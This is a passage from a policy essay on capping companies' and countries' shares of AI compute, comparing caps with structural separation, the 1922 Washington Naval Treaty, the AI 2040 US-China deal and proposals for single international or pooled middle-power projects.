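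| Room for discretion or favouritism | Defining layers, choosing assets, approving buyers and granting exemptions | Defining the total, attributing shared chips and granting exemptions |
| Cost of error | High, because a split is hard to reverse | Usually lower, because the regulator can correct the next count |
| Authority in the United States | Courts for individual illegal monopolies, Congress for the whole industry | Congress |
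| Authority in the EU | The Commission in individual cases as a last resort, new legislation for the whole industry | New legislation |
| Time to take effect | At least a year under the draft bill, and probably several | Months once a register exists, if courts do not suspend the cap |

Both tools risk favouritism. In the proposed AdX order, the plaintiffs could have approved or rejected the trustee's decisions "in their sole discretion". A government with similar power over an AI company could demand favours in return for a generous division of assets. The AI Futures Project thinks that well-run risk assessments would regulate AI better than simple compute percentages, but that a malicious government could abuse the assessments more easily. A share cap is as hard to abuse as other percentages only if officials cannot change the total it is based on or exempt a favoured company whenever they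 like.

A mistake would usually do less harm with a cap than with a split. If officials overestimate a company's share of compute, the company may lose a few months of growth. That could be a serious loss in a fast-moving industry, but the company keeps its staff, products and data centres. A mistaken split could end years of joint work on chips and models, and the engineers might never work together again. But a cap set far too low could also do lasting damage, so regulators would need good data before enforcing a tight limit.

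### Cloud companies as meters

Separation would make a share cap easier to enforce because an independent cloud company has to bill every developer that uses its chips. Outsiders now have to guess how many of Google's chips Google DeepMind uses. If a separate cloud company owned those chips, it would bill Google DeepMind for using them, and the regulator could ask for the bills.

The calculation is simple:

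average chips in use = chip-hours billed ÷ hours in the period

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a developer billed for 720 million chip-hours that month rented an average of 1 million chips. The regulator would convert each type of chip to H100-equivalents and add up the developer's bills from every cloud company. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so none of them can calculate Anthropic's total share alone.

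The bills would have to list reserved chips as well as those that were used. Anthropic has promised the three large cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean notes that it pays only as they deliver that capacity. Delivery records would therefore show when each group of chips should start to count toward the cap.

Public accounts are no substitute for this. Anthropic's two largest deals are with Google and Amazon, but each supplier's filings include its deal only as part of a bigger total, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The smaller SpaceX contract is easier to find because SpaceX described it separately in its prospectus. A regulator could require every supplier to report the same detail confidentially.

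A cloud company could also refuse to supply a developer that had reached its limit. But an integrated company has a reason to enforce the limit strictly against competitors and loosely against its own model team, and an independent one has a reason to keep a large customer happy. The law should therefore penalise cloud companies that knowingly supply too much, and auditors should compare their bills with the developer's payments and the data centre's power use.

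This method works only for rented chips. Meta and SpaceX already have their own data centres, and Anthropic plans to follow, as Forlini reports. The owner's AI work at those sites produces no cloud bill, so a regulator would have to rely on purchase records, power meters and inspectors.

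## Should caps apply to states as well as firms?

A cap meant to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead has to cover governments too, because a government can take control of the companies on its territory. But no higher authority can impose a cap on governments, so it would need the consent of the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and therefore the most to give up.

Suppose ten companies each have 10% of the world's compute. All of them obey a 10% cap, and the Herfindahl index is only 1,000. If all ten are in one country and its government orders them to pool their chips, that government controls all of the world's compute. The index calculated by government instead of by company is then 10,000, the highest possible.

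A government might well order a takeover of the AI companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement argues that leaders who believed in superintelligence would not leave it in private hands, and that the US government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. That reading of the act is open to dispute. A cap on companies would still make a takeover somewhat harder, since the government would have to overcome ten boards and ten workforces instead of one of each.

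### How countries divide the world's compute

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate, published on October 27, 2026, uses customs records and includes chips made in China. It measures where chips are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian.

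Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated in the United States. Five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that figure excludes SpaceX and other American owners.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put China higher, at 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, compared with about three quarters for the United States. But the dataset behind such estimates, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covered only a small part of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of power, and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031.

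Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in estimating China's compute. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they do overlap. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If only the smuggling estimate varies, China's share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then could be from 8% to 15%.

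An inspector might find some of these chips by comparing countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### What changes when the capped party is a state

A company has to obey a cap, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty or leave it later. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes the resulting problem for the United States and China. Their shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not settle which country should be ahead. The United States would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, and China would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

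Governments can also keep secrets that companies cannot. A foreign government can declare a data centre a military site and turn inspectors away, and the technology to check what its chips compute is not ready yet.

A domestic law could exempt the armed forces, but a treaty that did so would be nearly useless, because a government could transfer chips to its army. Counting only military chips would fail too, since a government in a crisis could requisition commercial ones within hours. A state's total should therefore include every chip it could command, both on its territory and in its companies' foreign data centres. Some chips would then count towards two countries' totals. If an American company owned a data centre in Malaysia, for example, the American government could give orders to the company and the Malaysian government could seize the building.

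A cap on states would not protect people from their own government. A ruler with 30% of the world's compute might be unable to dominate other countries but still have more than enough AI to escape control by domestic courts and voters.

### The naval ratios of 1922

The closest precedent for agreed shares is the Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922. It limited the total weight of each power's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

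| Party | Limit on capital ships, in tons | Ratio | Share of the five-power total | Limit on aircraft carriers, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 31% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 31% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 18% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10% | 60,000 |

The limits were absolute amounts in agreed proportions, so the treaty combined a fixed ceiling with something like a share cap. The parties also scrapped ships and agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years. They agreed to measure ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

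Japan accepted a smaller share partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. China might similarly want something other than chips, such as access to algorithms, in return for accepting less compute than the United States.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let navies build as many cruisers as they liked if each weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than eight inches, so they competed by building cruisers of exactly that size. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the weight limit. The treaty also left out destroyers and submarines. A second treaty in 1930 limited all these types for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy rejected its main limits.

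Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and Japan eventually demanded equality. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

Rival powers can therefore agree on unequal shares without a world government, and keep roughly to them for more than a decade. But the naval limits could stay the same for years because the parties had stopped building. A treaty on compute would have to allow for growth of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the world's compute would grow about 11-fold during a two-year notice period, and a party that had decided to leave could use that time to get far ahead. Competition would also move to whatever the treaty didn't count, as it did with cruisers. In AI, it would probably move to better algorithms.

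### The same ceiling for everyone

The draft treaties with fixed ceilings, such as the one by Scher and colleagues, set the same limit on training for every country but would not close the gap in AI labour. A country with 72 units of compute could still run about seven times as many copies of a model as a country with 10.

One way to make countries accept such rules is to withhold chips from those that refuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose AI regulation met an international agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The threat would be credible because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the agreement would give the exporting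 countries great power over everyone else, and the exporters would find it much harder to discipline one another.

### A ceiling that two rivals raise together

*AI 2040* relies on an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments would jointly track chips and set a limit on AI capability, which they would raise together at the same rate, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train the models, and people everywhere could use them. Other governments would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but hardly any vote.

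The plan aims to let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels of capability, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers would have to publish their research, which would help those behind catch up. The plan would also transform the distribution of compute, as figures from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* show. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's current estimate and the shares Europe 2031 assumes for 2031.

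| Division of compute | United States | China | Everyone else | US compared with China | US compared with all others combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 7.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Europe 2031's assumption for 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| *AI 2040*, before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 times | 4 times |
| *AI 2040*, in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 times | 0.5 times |

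The American advantage over China in the last row is almost the same as the 5:3 naval ratio between the United States and Japan. That row would also be the only one in which the rest of the world could outweigh the United States.

To fall to a 35% share, the United States would have to add chips much more slowly. If it stopped at today's 72 units, other countries would have to grow from 28 units to about 134 to bring its share down that far. That would take them about 16 months at the current rate of growth, and they would need American-designed chips to do it.

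Forethought worries that this makes China too strong if the deal fails. China would have more compute and the same published algorithms as its rivals, and its industrial strength might then let it win. Forethought still expects the plan to reduce the danger of an AI takeover more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

The plan would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them an encrypted signal. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same threat from the United States.

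Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and lose nothing. Destruction would also hurt China's relative position. Each country would be left with its stored chips, in their old proportions, so the American advantage would go from about 2:1 back to 10:1.

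A collapse of the deal becomes more dangerous as compute grows. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. On that estimate, progress would be 25 times as fast as without the build-up if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. Forethought therefore leans towards freezing the amount of hardware at first and letting algorithms improve slowly, although it isn't sure which approach is safer.

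### Who would settle disputes?

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. In general, countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

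The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes does. Few governments would give a rival power over their economies without knowing how to resolve a disagreement short of destruction. Any voting rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China. The threat would also be harder to manage than the nuclear one, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

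The plan's defenders reply that they considered a more detailed structure and would welcome a better one. They think research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute.

That may be true once the deal is in force, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign. A share cap has an advantage here over a limit on capability, which requires a new judgement about every technique. It is closer to the naval treaties, where governments could argue about ratios before signing and then mostly count ships.

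The critic also fears that the inspection system would give governments more power over their own citizens, even if the treaty balanced power between states. According to the essay, the plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that guarantee not to keep users' data, but up to 100 billion for services with no such guarantee, so governments could monitor nearly everything people did with AI. The defenders answer that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that it spreads leading AI across more companies and countries.

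### One exempt project

Another design bans advanced AI development everywhere except in a single international project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a project in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member states would support it jointly and share the benefits.

Belfield proposes a partnership of companies and governments led by the United States and its allies. It would begin as a pilot, gradually absorb other projects, and seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than projects run by one company or one country.

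However, the exempt project is also a concentration of power. If nobody else may develop leading models, it has all of the compute that matters most for a decisive lead. Its members could check one another only if none of them could take it over, and the country hosting the data centres would have an obvious opportunity to do so. Countries outside an allied project would have no check on it. Forethought warns that no other organisation could examine the systems of a single national project, and the same concern applies here.

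Safeguards could reduce the danger, such as placing the chips in several countries and requiring more than one government's approval to run them. The design may still make sense to people who think any race between developers would end in disaster, but it is the riskiest of these proposals for preventing concentrated power.

### Pooled compute among middle powers

Smaller countries could also combine their resources to create another competitor. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, addresses "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. Adopting foreign AI makes these countries dependent on it, but avoiding it may leave them behind economically and militarily. The report concludes that existing, planned and achievable compute in Europe and other bridge powers would probably be enough to produce leading models within a few years, if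 they coordinated how they used it.

Even a pool of every country except the United States and China would have only about 18% of the world's compute by Epoch AI's estimate, a quarter of the American share. Several of those countries would never join, and American companies own many of the data centres in the others. But a pool with a tenth of the world's compute might still stay within months of the leaders, as Chinese developers have done.

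The pool is the only one of the four designs that needs no consent from Washington or Beijing, although it needs a supply of chips. It adds a competitor without limiting the existing ones. If states later agreed on a share cap, the pool would probably have to count as a single holder, but its share would be well below any cap the United States was likely to accept.

### Can one country cap its own companies?

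Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled nothing about compute when they met in autumn 2026. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the November meeting in Shenzhen (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that agreement doesn't limit either country's chips. A country that wants a cap soon would therefore have to begin by adopting one on its own.

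The main objection is that a cap could let a rival take the lead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. Anthropic also wants the United States to protect its lead in compute. It attributes China's near-parity in models to talent, loopholes in export controls and the distillation of American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Chinese developers have in fact stayed close with far fewer chips, so the American lead in compute may matter less than it appears to.

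The lead could also shrink quickly if chips that a cap stopped American companies from buying went to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. A domestic cap would therefore need export controls alongside it.

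However, China would struggle to fill the gap from its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That argument also applies to a loose cap, but a strict one could be far more burdensome than safety tests.

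The AI Futures Project favours starting with domestic limits. Slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to steal, and the United States could relax its limits if China accelerated. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of an AI takeover falls from 75% to about 40% under rules that the United States could apply alone while staying ahead of China.

The effect on a country depends on whether the law limits its total compute or only divides that compute among companies. A pause on training would slow the whole American AI industry. A share cap on companies would mostly move chips from one American company to another, so the country would keep its 72% share.

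The level of the cap matters too, because China could pool its compute. A single Chinese national project could have twice as much compute as any American company under a 5% cap, whereas a 20% cap would let one American company have twice as much as the whole of China has now. The United States could respond to a low cap by merging its own companies' projects, but that would create the concentration the cap was supposed to prevent.

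The critic of *AI 2040* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months. By a rough calculation from the historical growth rates used by Gundlach and colleagues, halving the leading developer's compute would set it back by about three months, so it would take three successive halvings to use up the lead. A cap of 20% or 25% on use would have required no cut at the end of 2025, so the fear of losing to China is a strong argument only against a much lower cap.

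### Separation between states

AI chip production is divided among countries in a way that roughly resembles layer separation, although the division came about through specialisation rather than law. No country can currently produce a leading AI chip alone. American companies design most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory.

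This gives several countries the power to stop another's growth. Suppliers can't take back chips they have delivered, but if the world's compute kept growing at its current rate, the share held by a country that received no new chips would fall by more than two thirds in a year.

China shows how much lacking one layer of the AI supply chain can hold a country back. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

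The division does much less to restrain the United States. Most of the other suppliers are in allied countries that depend on American protection, and American export rules can reach foreign products made with American technology. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* therefore treats the United States and its partners as a coalition when comparing their strengths with China's in each layer. A separation rule would forbid companies from having such close ties between layers.

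Countries are free to try to build the layers of the AI industry they lack. A treaty could forbid this, but China is unlikely to agree to depend on its rivals forever. Countries also have a reason to fight over Taiwan because so much chip manufacturing is concentrated there.

*AI 2040* proposes a more deliberate separation, in which one country would own the chips and its rival could shut them down. That would restrain the United States as well as China, and would work on chips already in use. But Forethought warns that a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres.
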